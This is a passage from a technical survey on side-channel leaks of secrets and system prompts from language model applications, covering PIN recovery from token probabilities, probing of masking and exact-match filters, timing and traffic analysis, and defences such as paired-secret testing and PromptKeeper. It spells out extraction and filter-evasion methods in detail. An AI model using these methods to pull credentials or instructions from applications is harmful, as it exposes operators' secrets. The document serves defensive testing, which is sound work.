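Stronger instructions reduced the leak but did not stop it. In a separate run with the original instruction, a single list was enough to identify which of five conditions it came from 79.2% of the time. This fell to 60.0% when the system prompt told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, and to 50.4% when it told the model to act as if there were no password. A warning that someone would check the output for leaks lowered it to 44.0%, still more than twice the rate expected from guessing. These instructions leave the PIN in the context, and the model keeps a representation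 of it while writing. A simple classifier could read the PIN's first digit from the model's internal activity at the first token of a list, with 97.8% accuracy on PINs outside the classifier's training set.

A real filter with this rule would help the attacker further. The researchers used theirs only to choose which lists to analyse, and did not use the fact that a list had passed in their scoring. But if 4826 appears in a list that passed, an attacker who knows the rule can rule out 4826, every rearrangement of its digits and every number that differs from it in one digit. If the 200 numbers in twenty lists are spread uniformly over the even numbers, the attacker can eliminate about 6,000 of the 10,000 candidates before calculating any probabilities.

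### What the attack needs

The attack's biggest limit is that it needs the model's weights. An attacker can download them if the application runs an openly available model, but not if it uses a commercial model whose weights are private. Scoring with a different model works poorly. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers scored Qwen's lists with Phi-3.5-Mini or OLMo-2-7B than with Qwen itself. They leave to future work whether an attacker could approximate the scores well enough by sampling many replies from a private model.

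The attacker also needs the rest of the system prompt, or something close to it. This is a weaker obstacle, since users often extract system prompts or work out their contents.

Phi and OLMo leaked less than Qwen. When each model scored its own output, the researchers could use a single list to pick the correct option from seven (six PINs and a control) 68.6% of the time for Qwen, 59.1% for Phi and 44.3% for OLMo, compared with 14.3% for guessing. In small tests of full recovery, they found one of six PINs from Phi's lists and none of six from OLMo's.

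This attack works only if the task lets the model choose among several valid answers. When asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the model gave nearly identical lists whatever the PIN, and accuracy fell to the 20% expected from guessing. A question about the alphabet has only one correct answer, so it is nearly useless for this attack, although it is ideal for probing a character-altering filter. Longer output does not always improve accuracy, which was lower for lists of 32 integers (64.8%) than for lists of ten even integers.

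It is unclear how well the attack would work on longer secrets or in ordinary prose. The main experiments used numbers for both the secrets and the outputs, which may make the secret's influence on the output unusually strong. Longer secrets are also harder to search for. An attacker can score 10,000 PINs, but scoring every possible six-character password on just one list would take 56.8 billion runs of the model. The attacker would need a search method that can identify partly correct passwords, and nobody has shown that one exists for passwords like b7Kq2x.

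### Adding noise to the token probabilities

Since the leak comes from the probabilities, a developer could try to obscure them. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each token a raw score called a logit. Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the logits of the 22 tokens that Qwen uses to write numbers. They tried noise with standard deviations of 2 and 4, and used perplexity to measure the effect on ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

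| Noise | PINs recovered | Perplexity, noise on number tokens | Perplexity, noise on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 1 of 6 | 8.80 | 19.3 |
| Standard deviation 4 | 0 of 6 | 10.27 | 252 |

Six PINs are too few to be sure that noise reduced recovery. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06 for the difference between four recovered PINs and none, and 0.24 for the difference between four and one. The comparison is also uneven, because the runs without noise stored the model's weights at 16-bit precision and the noisy runs at 8-bit. The researchers say the test does not establish that noise works. The main experiment provides some indirect support, because it recovered 48% of PINs at 8-bit precision without noise. At that rate, an attacker would fail on all six about 2% of the time by chance.

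The attacker in this test also scored the lists as if there had been no noise. An attacker who accounted for the noise or collected more lists might recover more PINs.

The perplexity figures understate the harm from noise on number tokens, because the test text was Wikipedia prose, in which most tokens are not numbers. Suppose a chatbot is giving a phone number, and the correct digit is 150 times as likely as a particular wrong one. At the higher setting, the noise would make the wrong digit the more likely of the two about 19% of the time. This would be unacceptable in a chatbot that handles orders or account balances.

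The effect of noise also depends on where it is added. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding noise to a model's weights made subliminal learning more effective. This noise stays the same from one reply to the next, so it can create new links between unrelated tokens instead of blurring existing ones.

Differential privacy is a more principled approach because it can put a limit on how much an output reveals about its input. *DP-Fusion* (2025) applies it to sensitive tokens in a model's context. One of the simpler methods the paper considers mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely. With an equal mix and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the 14% and 10% chances of an "8" become almost exactly 7% and 5%. An "8" is still 1.4 times as likely under one PIN as under the other, even though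 about half of the tokens in the reply are now random.

Bhardwaj and colleagues favour keeping credentials out of any context that produces visible replies.

### Delays and interrupted streams

The attacks on wording work with or without a filter. A filter affects timing, however, because it takes time to check text and may have to hold the text back until it finishes. This effect matters most in applications that stream replies, showing text as the model produces it.

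AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to filter a streamed reply. By default, the filter collects one or more chunks, scans them and then releases them, which delays the text. Developers can instead have the filter send each chunk immediately and scan it in the background. If the scan finds a problem, the filter blocks the chunks that follow. This mode cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because the user may already have received it.

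NVIDIA offers a similar choice in its toolkit for adding checks to language model applications. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit by default sends each chunk of 200 tokens to the user before checking it, and ends the stream with an error message if the check fails. A password would usually fit in one chunk, so the user would see it before the error appeared. Developers can instead have each chunk checked before it is sent, so that the user never sees blocked text.

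Even in the safer order, an interrupted stream reveals more than a blocked reply, because it shows roughly where the match was. Suppose the filter looks for the exact password, and the attacker knows its six characters but not their order. If the filter blocks whole replies, the attacker needs up to ten replies to find the right one of the 720 arrangements. If the reply is streamed, the attacker can ask for all 720 at once. At about five tokens each, they fill 18 chunks, and the chunk where the stream stops narrows the list to about 40. Smaller chunks make an application feel faster but narrow the list further.

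A delay leaks information only if it depends on the secret. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the delay from a filter that checks each sentence for harmful content. In a simulation with replies of 160 tokens on average, one check at the end added 36 milliseconds. Pausing after each of 16 chunks added 576 milliseconds, while checking each chunk as the model wrote the next usually added 36. These figures apply when the filter lets a reply finish, so they depend on the reply's length and not on what the filter checks for.

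Acting on a match usually takes extra time. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested filters that sent flagged replies to another model for rewriting. Unflagged replies skipped this step, which took 0.47 seconds on average in an internal test and 1.6 seconds in a public one. A version that used a language model to decide how to handle each reply took 13.8 seconds. Rewriting hides the fact that the filter reacted, but a user who times the replies may notice it. Generating a new reply can cause a similar delay.

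The delay a filter adds also depends heavily on its type. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a filter that writes out its reasoning, which took about 10 seconds per decision, with one that only outputs a label, which took 68 milliseconds. If a filter writes longer reasoning when it finds something suspicious, the delay may reveal its decision.

All of these measurements come from filters for harmful content, and no published study seems to have tested how well an attacker could recover a secret from such delays. Ordinary variation in response times would make recovery harder. If replies to the same question vary with a standard deviation of one second and the attacker knows the normal average, detecting an extra 0.47 seconds with an error rate of 2.5% would take about 70 repetitions, while a 13.8-second delay would be obvious the first time.

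The length of a reply can give the same information as its timing. Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 rewritten replies. On average, those that still answered the question shrank from 382 words to 248, and those that became refusals shrank from 326 to 61. Length can also reveal an instruction when no filter reacts. For example, if a hidden rule limits emails to 100 words, a user can ask for several long emails and count the words.

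An outsider can estimate a response's length from its timing, because a model takes longer to write more tokens. *Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that total response time can reveal which language a model is translating into, or which of two categories it has assigned to a text, when the possible answers typically differ in token count.

### What a network observer can learn

Length and timing also expose users to people outside the conversation, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. These observers see only encrypted traffic and want to know what a user is discussing. Output filters do not cause this leak. It comes from streaming and from encryption that hides the content of a message but not its size:

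```
size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant
```

If a service sends one token per message, the message sizes reveal the length of each token. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into sentences. They reconstructed 27% of an AI assistant's responses accurately and inferred the topic of 53%. In one example, the assistant asked for "more details" about a rash and what it looked like. The reconstruction had "some details" and "feel like", each with one wrong word of the same length as the original.

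In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) aimed only to identify the topic, which also works when a service sends several tokens at once. They asked 28 models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to spot the money-laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. On their accuracy score, 100% is perfect and guessing gets just under 50%. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the models. (The paper gives 17 in its text, but its table supports 13.) Size usually revealed far more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100.0% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone.

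The paper's most alarming claim is less certain. The paper projects that, for 17 of the models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering without a false alarm if one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. Judging by the published figures, the test set had only about 2,340 unrelated questions, which is too few to establish this. For an observer who finds 20% of the target conversations, one false alarm among those questions would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to about 4%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projections go beyond their data.

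Services can make the traffic less informative by adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in batches or inserting fake messages. In the paper's summary, each defence lowered the score for GPT-4o-mini, one of the hardest models to protect, by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Padding, for example, reduced it from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft, where both researchers work, still considers its own padding enough to remove the practical risk, and reports that OpenAI, Mistral and xAI have also added protections.

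According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), padding and batching have made Weiss and colleagues' method ineffective, but reconstruction from tokens is still possible in specialised fields such as medicine and law. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that the type of question affects the timing of the encrypted response even when the model is the same, so hiding message sizes still leaves some information in the timing.

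An output filter can weaken this leak as a side effect. If it holds back 200 tokens and releases them together, the observer sees a few large bursts instead of many small messages. But if the filter replaces a blocked reply with a short fixed message, the observer may recognise that message by its size and learn that the user asked for something the filter blocked.

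## Testing a filter for leaks and spotting probes in use

Searching an application's replies for the password finds direct disclosure, but it misses indirect leaks such as a masked "b", a refusal that confirms a guess or a delayed reply. In each of these cases, what the user sees depends on the secret. A developer can test for such leaks by running the whole application with two different secrets, sending the same messages both times and comparing everything the user can see.

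### Noninterference

The test follows from the definition of noninterference that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* explain it with a machine that changes state at each command and shows each user an output. One group of users does not interfere with another if removing the first group's commands from any sequence would leave the outputs the second group sees unchanged.

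In a chatbot, the developer's choice of secret plays the part of the first group's commands, and the user is the second group. If f(secret, query) is again the visible reply, noninterference means:

```
f(secret 1, query) = f(secret 2, query)    for all secrets and all queries
```

If the model samples at random, each possible reply must instead have the same probability under both secrets. A single run can't show whether this holds. For example, the reply "The letter after a is *." might come from a filter that masks the letter "b" whatever the password is.

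Even an exact-match filter fails this strict standard, because it confirms a correct guess. Any filter that visibly reacts to the secret will therefore probably fail some tests. The most useful result is the length of the shortest guess that triggers the filter, because it largely determines how many guesses an attacker has to test.

Comparing pairs of runs is a good way to expose mistakes that look harmless. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) designed simple processors that were supposed to keep secret numbers from affecting public memory. A testing tool generated random pairs of programs that differed only in their secret numbers. Its first counterexample to a naive design was a four-instruction program that used the secret, 0 or 1, as an address and stored a public number there. The program never wrote the secret to memory, but anyone could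 work it out from which location had changed. The paper's best methods found more than 45 planted bugs.

### The paired-secret test

1. Make up two secrets of the same form that differ in one character, such as b7Kq2x and b7Kq2y. Don't use the live password, because the test will copy it into logs.
2. Write a fixed list of prompts. Include recitals of the alphabet and digits, questions about neighbouring letters, and requests to repeat every fragment of both secrets, from single characters to the whole string. Add ordinary questions and some tasks with many valid answers, such as choosing random numbers.
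3. Save a set of model replies and pass the same replies through the filter with each secret. If the filter is deterministic, any difference is a leak and one run is enough.
4. Run the whole application, putting each secret everywhere the real one would go. Start from the same state each time, and alternate between the secrets in random order.
5. Repeat each prompt if the model's replies vary.
6. Compare the text, length, delay and error codes, along with anything else the user receives.
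7. Correct for the number of comparisons, then retest any apparent leak with new runs.
8. Repeat the test with other pairs, changing each position in turn.

The echo prompts in step 2 use the developer's main advantage over an attacker, which is knowing the test secret. If a filter reacts to any three neighbouring characters of the password, a random three-character string has only 4 chances in 238,328 of triggering it, so a tester who tried random strings would probably conclude that the filter was safe. The developer can try all four three-character fragments of the password immediately.

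Step 5 is still necessary at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial model services can give different outputs for the same prompt even at that setting. Step 3 avoids this problem when testing the filter, but it cannot detect leaks that come from the model.

### Testing a character-altering filter

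The table shows step 3 for the filter that replaces every character of the password with an asterisk.

| Saved model reply | Shown with b7Kq2x | Shown with b7Kq2y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Paris is the capital of France. | Paris is the capital of France. | No |
| The letter after a is b. | The letter after a is \*. | The letter after a is \*. | No |
| The letter after w is x. | The letter after w is \*. | The letter after w is x. | Yes |
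| abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz | a\*cdefghijklmnop\*rstuvw\*yz | a\*cdefghijklmnop\*rstuvwx\*z | Yes |

The second row shows why one pair isn't enough. The asterisk reveals a "b", but both passwords contain that letter, so the comparison finds no difference. Testing b7Kq2x against c7Kq2x would expose this leak.

A developer can also choose a pair to answer a narrower question. For example, comparing b7Kq2x with x7Kq2b tests whether a filter reveals the order of the characters, and this filter does not.

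### Testing an occasional refusal

Suppose the application refuses a certain prompt 5% of the time with one secret and never with the other. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal is:

```
1 − 0.95^n ≥ 0.95
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4
```

The developer therefore needs 59 runs with the first secret. At the 40% refusal rate that Serpa and colleagues observed in MiMo, six would be enough.

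One refusal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the secret caused it. With the same number of runs for each secret, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06 for five refusals against none and p = 0.03 for six against none, so the developer needs at least six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least six, the developer needs 208 runs with each secret.

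Testing many prompts requires even stronger evidence for each leak. If the developer compares four kinds of output for each of 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.05 could produce about 20 false alarms even if nothing leaks. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the 400 comparisons, giving 0.000125. The same leak would then have to produce 14 refusals against none, which takes about 410 runs per secret. The developer can use fewer runs by testing every prompt 59 times with each secret, then retesting only the prompts that showed a difference. The correction then has to cover only the retested prompts, provided the developer does not reuse the first results.

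### Comparing wording and delays

A model that varies its wording will give different replies even when the secret is the same, so the developer has to compare many replies for each secret.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. The judge receives a secret word and two texts, and must pick the text written by a model that was given that word. The other model was given a different word in some trials and no word in others. Guessing would be right half the time, and a judge that is right in 60 of 100 trials just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.057). The paper corrects for multiple comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. This is less strict than dividing the threshold by the number of tests, and suits a developer who plans to retest.

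A developer can also compare two collections of replies with a statistical test, which doesn't need a judge. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed such tests to check whether a service's replies come from the same distribution as a reference model's, and released them as a Python package. To test a filter for leaks, the developer would collect both sets of replies from the same application, with a different secret for each.

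*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for testing whether delays leak information. Some services answer faster when a prompt begins like a recent one, because they reuse earlier calculations. If they share these calculations between customers, a fast response can reveal what someone else has asked. The researchers collected 250 timings that should have been fast and 250 that should not, in random order. They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the shares of responses that have arrived after the same delay. They detected reuse at 8 of 17 providers and sharing between all customers at 7.

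Their significance threshold was one in 100 million, which makes sense for a public finding about a named company. With 250 timings on each side, the two shares have to differ by about 27 percentage points to meet it. A developer looking for leaks in their own application can tolerate more false alarms, and at a threshold of 0.05, a difference of about 11 points is enough.

### Estimating the size of a leak

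The paired test can show that something leaks, but testing only two secrets gives little information about how much. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) presents an open-source tool that estimates the amount without access to a system's code. The developer runs the system with many known secrets and records the outputs. The tool then learns to guess the secret from the output. Comparing its success rate with that of guessing without the outputs gives an estimate of the min-entropy leakage.

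Nobody can test all 56.8 billion passwords this way, but a developer could fix the first five characters as b7Kq2 and try all 62 possibilities for the sixth. Suppose the prompt asks for all the letters and digits. The character-altering filter would produce 58 different outputs, because the five passwords that repeat an earlier character all produce the same one. Someone who saw the output and made the best possible guess would be right for 58 of the 62 passwords, compared with one in 62 without the output. The filter therefore leaks 5.86 bits, almost all of the 5.95 bits needed to identify the sixth character.

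Older tools count how often each output occurs with each secret. This takes too many runs when there are many possible outputs, and it doesn't work for continuous measurements such as time. F-BLEAU also uses nearest-neighbour methods, which guess the secret that produced the most similar recorded outputs. In one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, the simplest nearest-neighbour method needed 333 examples, compared with 35,016 for counting. In a version with more overlap between secrets, both methods needed about 153,000.

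Cherubin and colleagues stress that no estimator can guarantee accuracy from a finite number of examples. A low estimate may mean that the filter leaks little, or that the estimator has not learned the pattern. The estimate also applies only to the prompts and secrets tested, while an attacker can choose new prompts after seeing each reply.

### Outputs that are easy to overlook

A filter may check the model's answer but miss the same text elsewhere. Netresearch's *ADR-089* (2026) records such a case in an extension for TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites. An audit found that the extension's redaction step missed three places where a secret could appear: the model's reasoning, the system prompt sent to the model provider, and text sent with images. The developers extended the redaction to all three but left the arguments of tool calls unmasked, because a tool needs the real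 values to work.

These gaps expose the secret to different people. The extension displayed the reasoning in a test interface, while the system prompt and image text went to the provider. A developer should decide who the observer is before choosing what to compare.

Unfiltered reasoning also makes a filter's changes easier to identify. An attacker normally has to ask for familiar text, such as the alphabet, to know what the filter changed. If the application shows the original text in the reasoning and the altered text in the answer, the attacker can compare the two for any question.

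*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven places to check for leaks in systems where several AI agents work together: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and saved files. The study measured three of these in 4,979 runs and found sensitive data in the final answer in 27.2% of runs, and in at least one of the three places in 68.9%. Checking only final answers would therefore miss about 60% of the runs with a violation. The paper reports this as 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between the two percentages, so it is a share of all runs. Most of the additional exposure was in messages between agents, which matter for the paired test if a user or another outsider can read them.

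Response metadata, such as headers, also belongs in the comparison. Gu and colleagues could read server-side timing in more than half of the services they tested, often from undocumented response header fields. An application that forwards these fields gives attackers a less noisy timing measurement than they could make themselves.

### What a passed test is worth

Many published tests count a leak only when the secret appears in the output, which can make a leaking model look safe. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave eight models secret numbers and asked for them in five ways, from a polite question to a demand for the whole system prompt. The models refused all 160 requests, yet the researchers' decoders still recovered information about the numbers from the models' other outputs.

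The same gap affects tools that watch for leaks while an application is running. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a detector that scores each token as a model writes it. It looks for text shaped like a credential and for signs that the model has become unusually certain of the next token, as it might when copying a key. Depending on the score, the detector lets the token through, replaces it with [MASK], or stops the reply with [REDACTED]. In a simulated four-agent system, at least one secret leaked in 71.2% of 2,000 tasks without a defence and in none with PRISM. (The paper also says PRISM caught only 71.2% of leaks, which is hard to reconcile with none getting through. The calculation may have treated every task as a leak.)

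By the paper's definition, a task leaks only if the final output contains a secret, so the test could not detect information revealed by masks or interruptions. A backup check compares eight-character sequences in the output with hashed sequences from the protected secrets. If users can tell when this check finds a match, someone who knows seven consecutive characters of a key can find the next one in at most 62 tries. Hashing the stored sequences does not prevent this. Tapwal and colleagues leave encoded and fragmented disclosures to future work. The full detector needs the model's token probabilities, and a version without them leaked secrets in 1.4% of tasks.

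The paired test can detect these side channels, but a pass is weak evidence of safety. If a prompt gets no reaction in 59 runs, the true rate could still be almost 5%, and an attacker who sent it 5,000 times would see up to about 250 reactions. The test also covers only the prompts on the list. Hriţcu and colleagues found that their choice of random programs greatly affected how quickly they found bugs. They used testing to remove mistakes before attempting a mathematical proof, not as a replacement for one.

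### Spotting probes

Because testing will miss some leaks, an operator also needs to watch for people looking for them. Probing tends to be repetitive. Debenedetti and colleagues counted only 6,402 different 20-character openings among the 137,063 chats in the 2024 contest. Other signs include requests to repeat lists of random strings, questions that change one character at a time, and a filter that triggers often in one session or account.

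Monitoring works best against slow leaks, such as the extraction of private keys from a memorisation filter. It comes too late if reciting the alphabet once is enough to reveal the secret.

The simplest response is to end a session after several suspicious messages. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, tested this with data from Lakera, a security company whose online game challenges players to get a password out of a chatbot. Lakera collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in a randomised experiment. The researchers took successful attacks whose final message had passed every defence, and ran all the messages from those sessions through the defences. Ending the session at the third flagged message would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

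That figure probably overstates the protection against an attacker who knows about the limit, because the players had no reason to avoid being flagged repeatedly and could have changed their approach if they had. For example, an attacker who uses an exact-match filter to search 720 candidate passwords by repeatedly halving the list may have several replies blocked. By testing smaller groups, the attacker can always find the password within 38 replies, with at most two blocked, so a limit of three blocked replies would never end the session. Operators should therefore count messages that look like tests even if the filter does not react to them.

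### The cost to ordinary users

Harmless questions can look like probes. To measure this, Pfister and colleagues wrote 60 legitimate messages that they expected to confuse the defences, including a request for the first letter of the alphabet, then the second "and so on", and a question about how many Rs there are in "strawberry". They also used 1,000 ordinary messages from a public dataset. The table shows the share of messages that their combined defence wrongly flagged, and how this would affect a user who sends 20 such messages if the session ends at the third flag.

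| Messages and model | Wrongly flagged | Sessions of 20 messages ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GPT-4 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary, GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 38% |
| Borderline, GPT-4 | 26.3% | 93% |
| Borderline, GPT-3.5 | 42.0% | 99.8% |

The last column follows from the binomial formula that the paper uses to estimate this cost, where p is the share wrongly flagged:

```
1 − (1−p)^20 − 20 × p × (1−p)^19 − 190 × p² × (1−p)^18
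```

The formula assumes that flags are independent, but users tend to ask several questions about the same thing. A teacher preparing spelling exercises might hit the limit every day, while most users never do. An average across all users would hide this. An operator should therefore test the limit on messages from the application's own users, including those with unusual but legitimate tasks.

### When a ban reveals the answer

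A ban can reveal a filter's reactions even when the replies hide them. Suppose an application replaces every blocked reply with a convincing harmless one, but ends the session after three blocks. An attacker can test a guess by asking the chatbot to repeat it three times. If the session ends, the guess was right. A paired test that compares single replies would miss this, so the developer should also compare whole sessions, including bans and lost access.

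The operator can avoid this leak by basing visible bans only on what the user sends, such as the number of nearly identical messages or lists of random strings, so that bans don't depend on the password. When the filter reacts to the real password, it can still trigger a private alert so that staff can replace the password before the attacker finishes. An attempt to use a decoy can trigger the same alert.

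Attackers can also spread their probes over several accounts, which tempts operators to pool messages from all users, but pooling can expose those users to one another. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) studied a defence for image classifiers. The defence stored a fingerprint of every submitted image and rejected new images that resembled earlier ones, so anyone could submit an image to check whether another user had already submitted it. The researchers tried this with 1,000 images that the system had already received and 1,000 that it had not, and told the two groups apart without error.

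They suggest that such a defence could wait for a randomly chosen number of similar submissions before rejecting one, but did not test the idea. An attacker would learn less from a single rejection, but could submit the same image repeatedly. A chatbot operator who pools messages to find coordinated probing can have staff review the matches instead of rejecting them automatically.

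## Making the reply independent of the secret

A filter does not leak the secret if, after it has acted, the user sees only replies the application could have produced without the secret, and sees each one just as often. Frequency matters because even a chatbot that holds no password sometimes replies "I can't help with that." If a chatbot that does hold a password gives this reply more often when a guess is right, the refusal helps confirm the guess.

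To apply the rule, a developer can imagine a copy of the application that was never given the password. If a user asks what comes after "a", the copy also answers "b", so the application can release "The letter after a is b." unchanged, even though b7Kq2x contains a "b". The copy would not write "The letter after a is \*.", so the application should not either. The copy could write "The password is b7Kq2x." only by an extraordinary coincidence. The application therefore has to replace that reply, and the replacement is difficult to hide.

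### Refusals that the user could predict

Database researchers met this problem when they built auditors, programs that refuse a query if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's private data. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example with three private numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. An answer of 7 would have been safe, because the user would not know which number was 7. The answer would give away a number only if all three were 5, so the user can work out all three from the refusal.

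Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, the journal version of a paper from 2005, propose simulatable auditing. A simulatable auditor decides whether to refuse using only the new query and the earlier queries and answers. The user has all of this too and could run the same auditor, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. In the example, the auditor has to consider every set of three numbers that adds up to 15. For one of those sets, the answer would expose the numbers, so the auditor refuses whatever the real numbers are. To keep refusals predictable, it has to refuse even though this is unnecessary for almost any real data. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) suggests instead working out what each refusal reveals and taking that into account when auditing later queries.

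In a chatbot, users can predict a refusal if it depends only on what they typed and what they have already seen. The filter by Khomsky and colleagues that refused any message containing "secret" is predictable in this way. Users can get around it by choosing another word, but its refusals reveal nothing about the password. By contrast, nobody could predict a refusal triggered by a match with the password b7Kq2x unless they already knew it.

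### How PromptKeeper works

Predictable refusals can't deal with a model that states the secret in answer to an innocent-looking message. PromptKeeper, the defence by Jiang and colleagues, inspects the reply instead and replaces it if it seems to leak. It has four steps:

1. Before the application goes live, the developer collects replies that leak the system prompt and replies written without it, and fits a bell curve to the scores of each group.
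2. When a user sends a message, the model writes a reply with the real system prompt, and the application calculates the reply's score.
3. The application compares the heights of the two curves at that score.
4. If the reply looks more like the leaking group, the application discards it and generates a new one from a dummy system prompt.

The score is the mean log-likelihood, which is high when the model found its own words easy to predict:

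```
score = average of log(probability of each token,
                       given the system prompt, the query
                       and the tokens before it)

ratio = height of the leaking curve at this score
        / height of the non-leaking curve at this score
```

The application releases the reply if the ratio is below a cutoff. The developer sets the cutoff by choosing what share of leaking replies the test may wrongly pass, which was 5% in the main experiments. In an invented example, leaking replies have an average score of −0.3, non-leaking replies average −0.8, and both have a standard deviation of 0.15. At 5%, the cutoff corresponds to a score of about −0.55. A reply that scores −0.7 goes to the user. The application replaces a reply that scores −0.4, because that score is 28 times as common among leaking replies as among non-leaking ones. About 5% of non-leaking replies would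 also score above the cutoff and be replaced.

The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates these probabilities as it writes. However, many commercial services don't disclose them, so the method suits models that the developer runs. The two curves also depend on the quality of the samples used to build them. To collect leaking replies, the researchers used a question meant to make the model repeat its system prompt in several languages, but a model could also treat it as a request to translate one short sentence, and that reply would leak nothing.

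PromptKeeper protects whole system prompts and is less suitable for a short password. If five tokens of a 200-token reply spell out the password and the model is certain of each, the average in the example rises by only 0.02, far less than the 0.5 gap between the curves. A developer protecting a password would do better to search for the exact string and keep PromptKeeper's last step.

### Releasing the replacement unfiltered

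The researchers had the model draft a generic system prompt, then paraphrased it by hand until it was as long as the real one. This dummy prompt contains only instructions the model would follow anyway.

Suppose the filter searches for b7Kq2x, and a user asks the chatbot to repeat that string. The filter finds a match in the reply, and the application generates a second reply from the dummy prompt. That prompt doesn't contain the password, so the model repeats b7Kq2x as it would any other string. The application must release this second reply unfiltered, even though it contains the real password. Filtering it would again reveal whether the guess was right, which the replacement was supposed to prevent. The user learns nothing from the unfiltered reply, because they typed the string themselves and a wrong guess would have been repeated in the same way.

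False alarms also no longer leak the secret. If the filter wrongly flags "The letter after a is b", the second reply still contains "b".

The model must not receive the password in any other way when it generates the second reply. A developer should build the conversation history from the replies the user saw, because including an earlier reply that the filter withheld would put the password back in the model's input.

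### Tests against other defences

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They protected three collections of system prompts: 79 from OpenAI's GPT Store, 50 that a model had written from descriptions of other chatbots in the store, and 151 from a public list of role instructions. In one attack, they sent 16 hostile queries meant to make the model repeat, summarise or translate its instructions. In the other, output2prompt, they asked ordinary questions about what the chatbot could do, collected 64 replies, and used a separately trained model to reconstruct the system prompt from them.

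The table shows how closely the attackers' text matched the words of the GPT Store prompts, where 100 is a perfect match. The last row gives the score when there was no system prompt to steal. It is above zero because any two pieces of English share some words.

| Defence | Llama, hostile queries | Llama, ordinary questions | Mistral, hostile queries | Mistral, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
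| None | 56.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| Second model rewrites suspicious queries | 48.8 | 31.9 | 52.4 | 33.5 |
| Added instruction not to disclose | 55.6 | 31.5 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
| New reply if the text resembles the prompt | 25.7 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 33.8 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| No system prompt | 12.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |

Against hostile queries, PromptKeeper removed about 99% of the difference between an undefended prompt and no prompt. Against ordinary questions, it removed 78% with Llama and 60% with Mistral. The paper's statement that attackers stayed very close to the no-prompt level is therefore much more accurate for hostile queries than for ordinary questions. The defence in the fourth row also generated new replies, but it measured similarity with a tool trained mainly on English, and translated copies of the prompt could get past it.

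Protection makes replies follow the system prompt less closely, because replacement replies aren't based on the developer's real instructions. The researchers had GPT-4 rate how well replies followed the prompt, and varied the share of leaking replies that the test could pass from 1% to 50%. Letting more leaking replies pass improved the ratings but slightly weakened the protection.

### What can still leak

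The 5% error rate applies to each reply, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If each leaking reply independently has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one of 16 gets through is 56%. The published scores are averages over all 16 hostile queries, whereas a real attacker would keep the best result. With Llama, the scores varied about twice as much under PromptKeeper as with no system prompt, which is consistent with a few leaks getting through.

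Replies that pass the test can still leak the secret, because the model wrote them with the secret in its input. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* describes PromptKeeper as a monitor for content that states or implies the secret, and the lists of numbers that gave away PINs did neither. That attack needed the model's weights, but *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* shows that text alone can be enough. The attackers put numbers they had chosen into a commercial model's instructions, collected its replies to harmless requests, and trained a small decoder to recognise the traces the numbers left, which they then used on numbers they didn't know. In the best configuration, they recovered 82% of four-digit numbers exactly from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never leaked more than chance at four digits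 or more.

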